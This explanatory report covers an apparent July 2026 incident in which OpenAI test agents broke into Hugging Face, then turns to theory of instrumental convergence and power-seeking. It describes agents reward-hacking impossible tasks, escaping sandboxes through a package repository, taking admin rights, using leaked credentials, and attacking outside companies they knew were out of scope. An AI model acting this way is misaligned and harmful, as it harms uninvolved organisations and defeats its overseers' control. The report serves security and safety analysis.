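# AI agents that choose targets by where the information sits, and the risk to critical infrastructure

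## What does it mean to choose a target by where information sits?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. After six days of work at OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's automatic marking worked.

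The case belongs to a class of security threat in which an agent needs some information to reach its goal and picks its victim by where it believes that information is. The information might be a file, a password, an answer, or a fact about how someone will judge the work. The victim doesn't have to be rich, hated or important, or have any connection with the agent's task.

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its *goal* is the outcome its actions work towards, which can differ from the task people gave it. For example, a person may ask for a working program while the agent works towards a passing grade. The *scope* of a task is the systems and actions that the people who set the task meant to allow. Developers often try to enforce scope with a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other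 systems. A *credential* is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. In this report, an agent *believes* something if its written reasoning states it or if its actions make sense only on the assumption that it is true, whether or not the agent has a mind.

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. A program called the *scorer* decides whether an agent has passed. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents tasks with no solution, and its technical report on the incident treats what followed as *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Honest work cannot pass such a task, so an agent needs other information, which may be the answer or what the scorer checks. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues put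 more weight on the agents' efforts to learn how the scorer worked. The difference hardly mattered for Hugging Face, since either need led the agents there.

An organisation can become a target for information it does not have. The agents had only inferred that Hugging Face might host something relevant, and the inference seems to have been poor for their main purpose. Wijk and colleagues attribute the later drop in activity partly to a lack of results that would help to trick the scorer.

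Besides needing information and believing that a target holds it, the agent must be willing to leave its scope and able to get in. Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why a machine with a narrow task would want anything from strangers. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones.

### How defenders usually predict attacks

Defenders normally begin by asking who would profit from harming, robbing or spying on their organisation, and how badly those people want to do it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this a procedure in 2012 in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. Organisations using the guide rate each adversary's capability, intent and targeting on separate five-level scales. The intent scale runs from wanting to disrupt or deface computers to wanting to destroy a core part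 of the organisation's mission. The targeting scale runs from having no particular victim in mind to studying a single organisation, its staff, its suppliers and its partners.

Organisations can use these ratings to set budgets. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, describes a method that uses the same three measures and has an organisation base its level of preparation on the level of adversary it faces. An organisation that doesn't expect a serious adversary therefore won't prepare for one.

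This works fairly well with human attackers because their motives vary with the victim's industry, so a hospital can reasonably expect extortionists and a power company can reasonably expect spies. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Money was a motive in 99% of those in healthcare and 98% of those in finance and insurance. Among utilities, espionage was a motive in 71% and money in 36% (a breach can have more than one motive). Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect comparisons between industries, but they probably don't explain all of a gap this wide.

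The same procedure gives an agent in search of information an unusual set of ratings. Its capability may be high, but its intent falls in the lower half of the scale because it is trying to obtain something, not destroy anything. On targeting, it may work on one organisation for days like a dedicated spy, but the upper levels of that scale assume that such persistence goes with "high-value" information. NIST's glossary defines the sensitivity of information as the importance its owner assigns to it. The owner's ranking is a poor guide to what an agent will target, because the agent may think it needs a log of old test runs that the company would hardly bother to lock up.

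This is also why an organization's size, wealth and politics are poor predictors of whether an agent will target it. A thief cares how much the victim can pay, and a hostile state cares how much the victim's failure would harm its enemy. The agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks a system is to hold the item and how hard the system looks to enter. Revenue and nationality affect neither estimate. Size matters indirectly, because a large host of other people's data is more likely to hold any given file, and a well-known host is more likely to come up in the agent's reasoning. Hugging Face is both large and well known. But if a two-person firm has the only copy of what a task requires, it is a better target for that task than a bank.

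Spies also choose targets by where the information is, but their targets are easier to predict. What a government or a competitor wants to know is fairly stable, so a ministry or a manufacturer can guess what it would look for. An agent looks for whatever its current task requires, and that task can change from day to day without the potential victim being able to see it.

Defenders also count on attackers giving up and going elsewhere. An adversary that meets good defences may pick a less protected target, which is one form of what NIST calls threat shifting. Attackers can do this when they want something many targets have, such as money. An agent that wants one particular file can't go elsewhere unless somebody else has a copy, so good defences around the file push it towards whoever has access.

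### Holder, stepping stone, bystander

A system can therefore become an agent's victim in different ways. In an invented example, a publisher asks an agent to confirm the date of a poet's wedding. The agent reads in a public catalogue that a small-town museum keeps the poet's letters, which are not online. If the agent breaks into the museum's computers to read them, the museum is a *holder*, a system that the agent believes contains the information it wants. The museum is a holder even if the letters don't mention the wedding.

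Suppose the agent cannot get into the museum's computers directly, but the firm that sells the museum's tickets has a password to them. The agent enters the ticket firm to get the password, even though the firm has none of the letters and its staff may never have heard of the poet. The firm is a *stepping stone*, a system that the agent enters or uses only to reach a holder.

A primary school rents space on the same computers as the museum. The agent's searches overload them, and the school loses access to its timetable for a day. The school is a *bystander*, because the agent sought nothing from it and harmed it only as a side effect. The agent's reasoning may contain no mention of the school.

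OpenAI's agents used stepping stones in the July attack. The company reported that they used one outside account as a relay and another to store data. They also went through OpenAI's own research network, and Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, counts OpenAI as a victim of the intrusion alongside Hugging Face. An earlier side effect came on July 4, when, according to OpenAI, heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages. Human attackers harm bystanders too, sometimes on a far larger scale. A witness whose committee testimony appears on openparliament.ca recalled NotPetya, an attack that targeted Ukraine and then spread around the world.

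How much warning a victim could have depends on its role. The museum can at least ask what it keeps and who might want it. To get similar warning, the ticket firm would have to know what its customers keep, and the school would have to know about its landlord's other tenants.

This matters most where a failure would hurt the public. US law defines *critical infrastructure* as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction "would have a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. NIST's *critical infrastructure sectors* entry lists sixteen sectors, including energy, healthcare, water and information technology. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that a system meets the legal definition because of what would happen if it failed. An agent looking for a file ranks systems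 by what they contain or connect to, so it need not choose the systems that the law considers critical. A vital facility may hold nothing an agent would look for but still share a supplier or a password with an organization that does. The Congressional Research Service adds that an attack on a system outside the legal definition can still put the wider system at risk because so much is interconnected.

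Most such information sits in *information technology* (IT), the office computers and servers that store and move data. Physical equipment depends on *operational technology* (OT), the computers that monitor or control it. The examples in NIST's *operational technology* entry include industrial control systems and fire control systems. An agent looking for a document would mostly target IT, but an organisation's *attack surface* usually includes both. NIST's *attack surface* definition covers all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system, take data from it or cause an effect on it, which could be a lost file in IT or a stopped machine in OT.

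### What is old and what may be new

Human attackers have long entered one organisation to reach another. In March 2026 the maintainers of LiteLLM, a gateway that lets developers call language models from more than 100 providers, disclosed that one version of their software had shipped with a program that stole credentials. The Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* traces the program to an earlier compromise of LiteLLM's own supply chain. The attackers used that compromise to reach LiteLLM, and then used LiteLLM to reach developers who had only installed an update. Such routes are common, and Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of all breaches. NIST already mentioned suppliers and partners in the top level of its targeting scale in 2012.

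Software picks the target in other threats too. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's security centre (RSOC), describes a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed in July 2026. A person sent an AI agent a single instruction, and the agent then looked for victims unaided, weighing how severe a weakness was against how widely organisations used the affected software. The agent chose by opportunity, regardless of where any particular information was held, but the person behind it had set out to attack somebody.

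No person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The SANS Internet Storm Center wrote in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that "there was no external adversary." The Chertoff Group considers the incident the first publicly documented compromise of an outside company's live systems that no human initiated.

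"Nobody intended an attack" is true of the people involved, but it doesn't describe the agents well, because they planned one. People at OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test and had reduced the safeguards that normally restrain them, but nobody had asked them to hack anything outside it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway.

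The agents at Hugging Face do not fit neatly into NIST's scheme, which sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are individuals who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software, and environmental sources are disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control. The agents used an adversary's methods, but their actions began more like an accident. The classification matters in practice because NIST has organisations rate adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and all other sources by how far the damage would spread. When an agent's motive depends on a task that no outsider can see, it is probably safer to start by estimating the damage, because that does not require guessing why an agent would target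 the organisation.

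## How did OpenAI's agents come to attack Hugging Face?

According to OpenAI, on May 12, 2026, two months before the attack, an agent in one of its training runs got stuck on a task that depended on a file of protein data it could not open. It thought another agent in a separate environment might have the file, so it left a note naming the file and asking others to "upload if found!" The next day, a second agent in the same experiment needed the file. OpenAI had given this agent filtered web access. It searched public sources without success, then turned to Hugging Face because it thought the exercise might have come from there. To look further, it used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already public.

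OpenAI describes only an attempt, so the agent may never have found the file. But the July attack followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. The agent lacked something, guessed from what it knew about such exercises who would have it, and used a stranger's credential to look. The guess was sensible, since AI developers share many test datasets through Hugging Face.

### The package repository

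The first agent had left its note in a package repository. Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes mostly had no direct connection to the internet, but they needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software packages from public sources and stores them. Many agents shared the same login to it. The repository was one of the few systems that an agent stuck on a task could reach, and it had a connection to the outside.

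Agents tried early on to use the repository to reach other sites. On May 8, one agent working on a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive tried to make the repository connect to an outside site for it. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the repository in the process. By May 26, other agents had successfully exploited the same kind of flaw, which let them make the server contact outside sites on their behalf. They relied partly on tips that earlier agents had left on a message board, which had grown out of the notes about missing files.

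Also on May 26, agents in a separate research workload went to Hugging Face for one file. They requested it from two datasets, one published by OpenAI and one by somebody else. They also found six exposed user tokens and used Hugging Face's hosting service to set up a relay to the rest of the internet. The first thing they sent through the relay was a web search for the same file, so within two hours they had used Hugging Face both as a possible source of the file and as a route to look for it elsewhere.

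OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode is connected to the July intrusion. Even so, agents in separate experiments had looked for test material and settled on the same company. They did not need to copy one another to do this, but they may have picked up some of the habit from each other. The software developer Willison (2026) dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to June 11 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The new model could read earlier agents' messages, which were still in the repository.

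On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in how the repository renewed credentials and used it to make themselves administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. Responders looked more closely only because of the July 4 outage. They then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the repository offline and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

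The new agents reached the internet within hours. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began around 21:00 on July 7 (times here are UTC), and OpenAI dates the first visit to an outside website to 00:06 on July 8. The site was a public bug tracker for an open-source project, presumably because the agents' tasks concerned bugs in such software. Later that day, agents on a new message board were asking one another for public material about OpenAI's tests on Hugging Face.

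### A check that did not exist

An ExploitGym agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of data that the target program protects. At about 23:00 on July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the message board that most of the others came to use. It had concluded that the bug it was supposed to exploit could never expose the flag, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

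Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce a correct one for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and come to believe that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, and would fail any agent that had not used the intended bug. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

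The agents spent the following days, and broke into another company, largely to learn about a mechanism that did not exist.

The agents first looked for better internet access, since the repository was a clumsy way of reaching it. On the morning of July 9, they took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was using to run CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left open an address where anyone could run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents gained full control of the customer's environment but did not breach Modal's own platform. They may have come across the sandbox because it ran a related test, but they used it first for research online and later as the base for the attack.

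The same day, an agent found a login credential in a public archive of leaked text. It was for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents kept stolen credentials, results and attack code in the account until July 13. The account belonged to one of the service's users, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents got into the service's own systems.

OpenAI linked four outside accounts, each on a different service, to the incident. Two seem to be the Modal customer's account and the one at Organization 1. The agents only read from the other two, and according to OpenAI this did not help them compromise Hugging Face. The agents may have expected to find useful information in those two accounts and not found it, but the published facts are not enough to tell. The agents also used public tools such as text-sharing and screenshot websites, without breaking into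 them.

### Into Hugging Face

The search for a way in began at about 8:00 on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted a dataset of recordings of another AI model, GLM-5, working on CyberGym. The recordings might contain solutions, and the agents also hoped to learn more about the scorer by seeing how other runs had gone. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

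On the morning of July 10, an agent called 38148c found credentials exposed in a public dataset on Hugging Face. OpenAI counts 14 of them, all with permission to read and upload data. For the rest of the day, many agents requested access to private datasets and in a few cases received it. Other owners did not reply, and Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots.

The agents on the board did reject one proposal. An agent had found email credentials in the Modal customer's sandbox and suggested writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected seems to have been 38148c, which also opened the way into Hugging Face's servers.

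Before 5 a.m. on July 11, an agent used a weakness in how Hugging Face's machines processed user-uploaded datasets to expose internal files, including credentials for live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Around 4 p.m., an agent called JAN183411 used a second weakness in the same part of the system to run its own commands there. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

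The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying production machine. They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes. On July 13 an agent changed one private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached a release.

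Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder. In their summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The names and files of all five suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents left alone nearly everything else that an extortionist with the same access could have taken. This is some of the best evidence that information guided the agents' choices inside the company as well as on the way there.

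It is less clear why the agents would have wanted the code repositories and staff credentials. These could have contained information about the test or helped the agents gain further access.

| Affected party, July 8–13 | Role | What the agents wanted from it | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package repository | Stepping stone | A way to the internet and a place to leave messages | Outside websites from July 8; administrator control on July 13 |
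| Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | Stepping stone | Permission to read and upload data | 14 user credentials |
| Modal customer | Stepping stone | Freer internet access and a base for the attack | Full control of the customer's sandbox |
| User of "Organization 1" | Stepping stone | Storage for data and attack code | One account |
| Hugging Face | Holder; for some agents, perhaps a stepping stone to the test's own machines | Clues to the scorer, recorded runs, solutions | 41 production workers, staff and system credentials, four private code repositories |
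| Owners of benchmark datasets on Hugging Face | Holder, through Hugging Face | Recorded runs and solutions | Five datasets |

### How many agents took part

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which included the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked.

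About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The investigators looked separately at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack once somebody had found a way in, some perhaps only briefly. The board had attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, so this rate can't be generalized to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

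These headcounts are probably more reliable than any of the investigators' findings about motives. To check their coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. To work out motives, someone had to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They warn that it made mistakes and that its accounts often favored whichever agent it was reading about.

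OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public details. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Solutions or the scorer?

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI kept to its original explanation, that the agents were trying to get solutions. Hugging Face reached the same view in its own investigation.

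Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, in the hour when the most agents joined, and had an AI model label the reasons each one gave. Agents could have more than one reason. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or recorded runs, 66 as wanting infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, and 44 as partly just exploring. When it had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or recorded runs for roughly 30%. Redwood Research also reports that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

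Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from what they did. It couldn't determine the motive from the files they took, because a recorded run may contain a solution but may also show how the scorer treated one. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, but readers of its report can't check its conclusion against that reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report quotes almost none of the reasoning, unlike METR's report.

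The circumstances also support METR's account. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and so no solution to steal. They could also produce correct flags, and believed that only the scorer's check kept them from passing, so it makes sense that they would care more about the check. The exact shares are less certain, because they are a best guess about one hour of the attack, made with an unreliable reader, and the investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely. The investigators also say that the two main motives were often difficult to tell apart.

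Some agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. JAN183411 hoped for logs from earlier agents with the same task, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new. Others hoped that Hugging Face was running part of the test. One of them had the same task as PHASEONE10841, had taken over much of its work, and had coordinated hundreds of other agents. It wondered whether the programs under attack were running on Hugging Face's machines, in which case the agents could replace them with easier ones. It admitted this was unlikely and sent others to look, and they reported no connection. A quarter of the 100 agents had some hope of reaching the test through Hugging Face and resetting their target in this way.

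Who else could have become a victim depends on which side of the dispute is right. An agent looking for solutions has reason to enter only the few places that store them. If it is trying to learn how its work will be judged, it could plausibly find that out from anyone who has run the same test and kept the records, or from anyone who might host part of the scorer.

### Why the attack lost force

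The agents' activity at Hugging Face peaked on July 11 and then fell quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's findings, lists 7,677 of the recovered actions for that day, 3,892 for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13. Hugging Face did not lock the agents out until July 13, so the first and larger drop came while they still had access.

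Wijk and colleagues think the attack wound down because many agents stopped running and because it lacked useful results. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. The eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not discussed their budgets running out at the same time.

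It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. The best example of lost interest is the coordinator that was looking for the test's programs on Hugging Face's machines. It seemed to abandon the attack once the search failed, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have stopped running. The timing suggests that the mass stop was the main reason.

The remaining agents kept going, obtaining the larger CyberGym file later on July 12 and the code repositories early on July 13. That day, some of them returned to OpenAI's package repository and became administrators of it again. The falling numbers are weak evidence that agents leave a target when they don't find what they want there, since most of these agents never had the chance to show whether they would.

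### July 19, and how the companies found out

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own computers, so OpenAI was the best place to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Agents had targeted the company's test systems as early as July 9. One of them planted a doctored copy of a CyberGym program in the package repository so that the machine it was supposed to attack would load it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine loaded it.

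On July 19 agents got much further. Agents in one test run found key material that earlier agents had left in an openly readable part of the repository, and used it to become administrators again. This run used a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Agents also exploited a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the underlying machine, then moved through the connected systems. They read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including master keys for the package repository and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of parts of the test that other agents were connecting to.

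In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had used OpenAI mainly as a way to reach their target. In this case OpenAI may also have held the information they wanted, since it ran the scorer, though the keys and credentials they took were a means of further access. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began shutting the test down, agents also solved one of its challenges in the intended way.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion much earlier, through a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13 and got Modal to close the customer's sandbox to them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model they ran on. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the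 attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators therefore switched to an openly available model on their own machines.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read the disclosure and contacted the company on July 17, by its own account (Willison gives July 16), to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity around the package repository led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at Organization 1, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled.

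Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's repository. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and said so publicly the next day. The alert that led to this discovery had come from the agents' activity inside OpenAI. The company says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

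## Why would an agent want anything from systems its task does not involve?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and most of the reasons they gave were about passing it. Getting the company's files was what theorists call an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. A *final goal* is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.

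Philosophers and computer scientists had been writing about the instrumental goals of machines for almost twenty years before the attack. Most of them warned that a sufficiently capable machine could take power from humanity, and their critics have mostly disputed that conclusion. Explaining why an agent would raid a company for a few files requires far fewer assumptions, so the explanation can hold even if many of the critics' objections are right.

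### The chess robot and the paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also break into other machines and steal resources, because energy, time and matter help with almost any goal. Since the robot's goal concerns only chess, it has no reason to care whom this hurts.

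Omohundro's reason for expecting machines to behave like this comes from economics. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the values an agent places on its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to a theorem, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro expected machines that can modify themselves to remove such flaws. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his argument, objects that the theorem does not directly imply this. The theorem shows that irrational behaviour can waste resources, but an AI may not be driven to avoid that waste, and no real machine has the resources to calculate the expected utility of every action.

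Another example from the talk is closer to the July attack. The chess robot might keep an internal count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can stop playing and raise the count directly, which wouldn't help if its goal were to win games. Similarly, an agent that only wants to exploit a bug has no use for the scorer, but an agent that wants to pass has a reason to find out how the scorer works, wherever that information is.

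Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized Omohundro's idea into the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He first argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine might want only to count grains of sand. He then argued that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's current final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

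In his discussion of better reasoning, Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information, but not every kind. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between the expected value of an agent's best decisions with it and without it. Information that would never change a decision has no value. An agent may also prefer not to learn something if doing so takes too many resources, or if it can get reliable advice instead.

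Even a small task can give an agent reason to seek a lot of information. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop unless checking had a downside or it had something better to do. The July agents did something similar. They could already produce correct flags but kept investigating how the scorer would grade them, though they had more reason for doubt than Bostrom's agent.

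### Taking from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test these arguments, which until then had been verbal. The model divides the universe into regions, each with several possible states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows whichever strategy gives the highest total score.

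An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. It may still have a reason to act there, because it can use the region's resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term *cheap lunch* for a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces something extra. An example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy that went into making them.

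They prove three theorems about such regions:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of its best strategies leaves unused, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

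The paper illustrates this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. The agent has no energy and cares only about its home region, which starts as 000. If it uses only its home bits, the best it can do is burn one and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns the three bits in the other region, it can turn all its home bits into 1s and score 3. The agent therefore gains 2 by burning bits in a region it doesn't care about. By the third theorem, it would still burn at least one bit there even if it did care about the region, as long as the difference between the region's best and worst states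 was worth less than 2 to it.

A stranger's server can represent the other region. A resource in this model is anything that makes new actions possible, such as a stolen password. The model is poorly suited to explaining why an agent would seek a missing answer, because the agent in it already knows what every strategy would lead to and never has to look anything up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a more or less omniscient agent. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further instrumental goals, including acquiring some kinds of information.

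Information also differs from energy in ways that affect who is at risk. In the model, large resources elsewhere do not protect a region, because the agent will take from both places if both are worth the effort. But once an agent has a file, a second copy is usually of no use to it, so it has no reason to take the file from anyone else who has it. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

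Some critics argued that intelligent machines would trade and cooperate, because doing so also helps with many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent does so only when it gets more by trading and cooperating than by force. This fits the July attack fairly well, since some agents asked dataset owners for access before others broke into the servers.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

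In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent would do in a given environment across all the goals it might have. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to move between states and gets a reward that depends on its current state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal* policy earns the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards.

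Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* as:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* at the start, because the agent can't affect it. E means the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

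Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The central result is that, in environments with certain symmetries, "most" reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of these versions favour each action.

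For example, an agent might be able to shut down permanently or settle in any of three other states, and care only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward, and is therefore the best choice, in only 6 of them. This is roughly why Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

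Their proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. They acknowledge that in most real tasks agents can see only part of the situation, and that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but don't prove it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes a prediction about trained systems, but only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on.

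The agent's ignorance was the reason for the July attack, but neither the 2019 result nor the model with regions includes that ignorance. An agent that always knows exactly where it is and what its actions will do has no reason to search for information.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help with many aims, but most people don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent likewise has to weigh the drawbacks, the risks and its other options. In Gallow's example, a superintelligent agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

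Gallow then supposes that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. In any single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options. But Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance and, when she faces a series of decisions, options that give her more choices later. She also tends to preserve her desires in many cases.

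None of this amounts to a general tendency to seek resources or even to survive. For instance, if a safe option ends the game, Sia may prefer to play Russian roulette, because she will have more choices if she lives. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but is mostly false.

Other philosophers have questioned further steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

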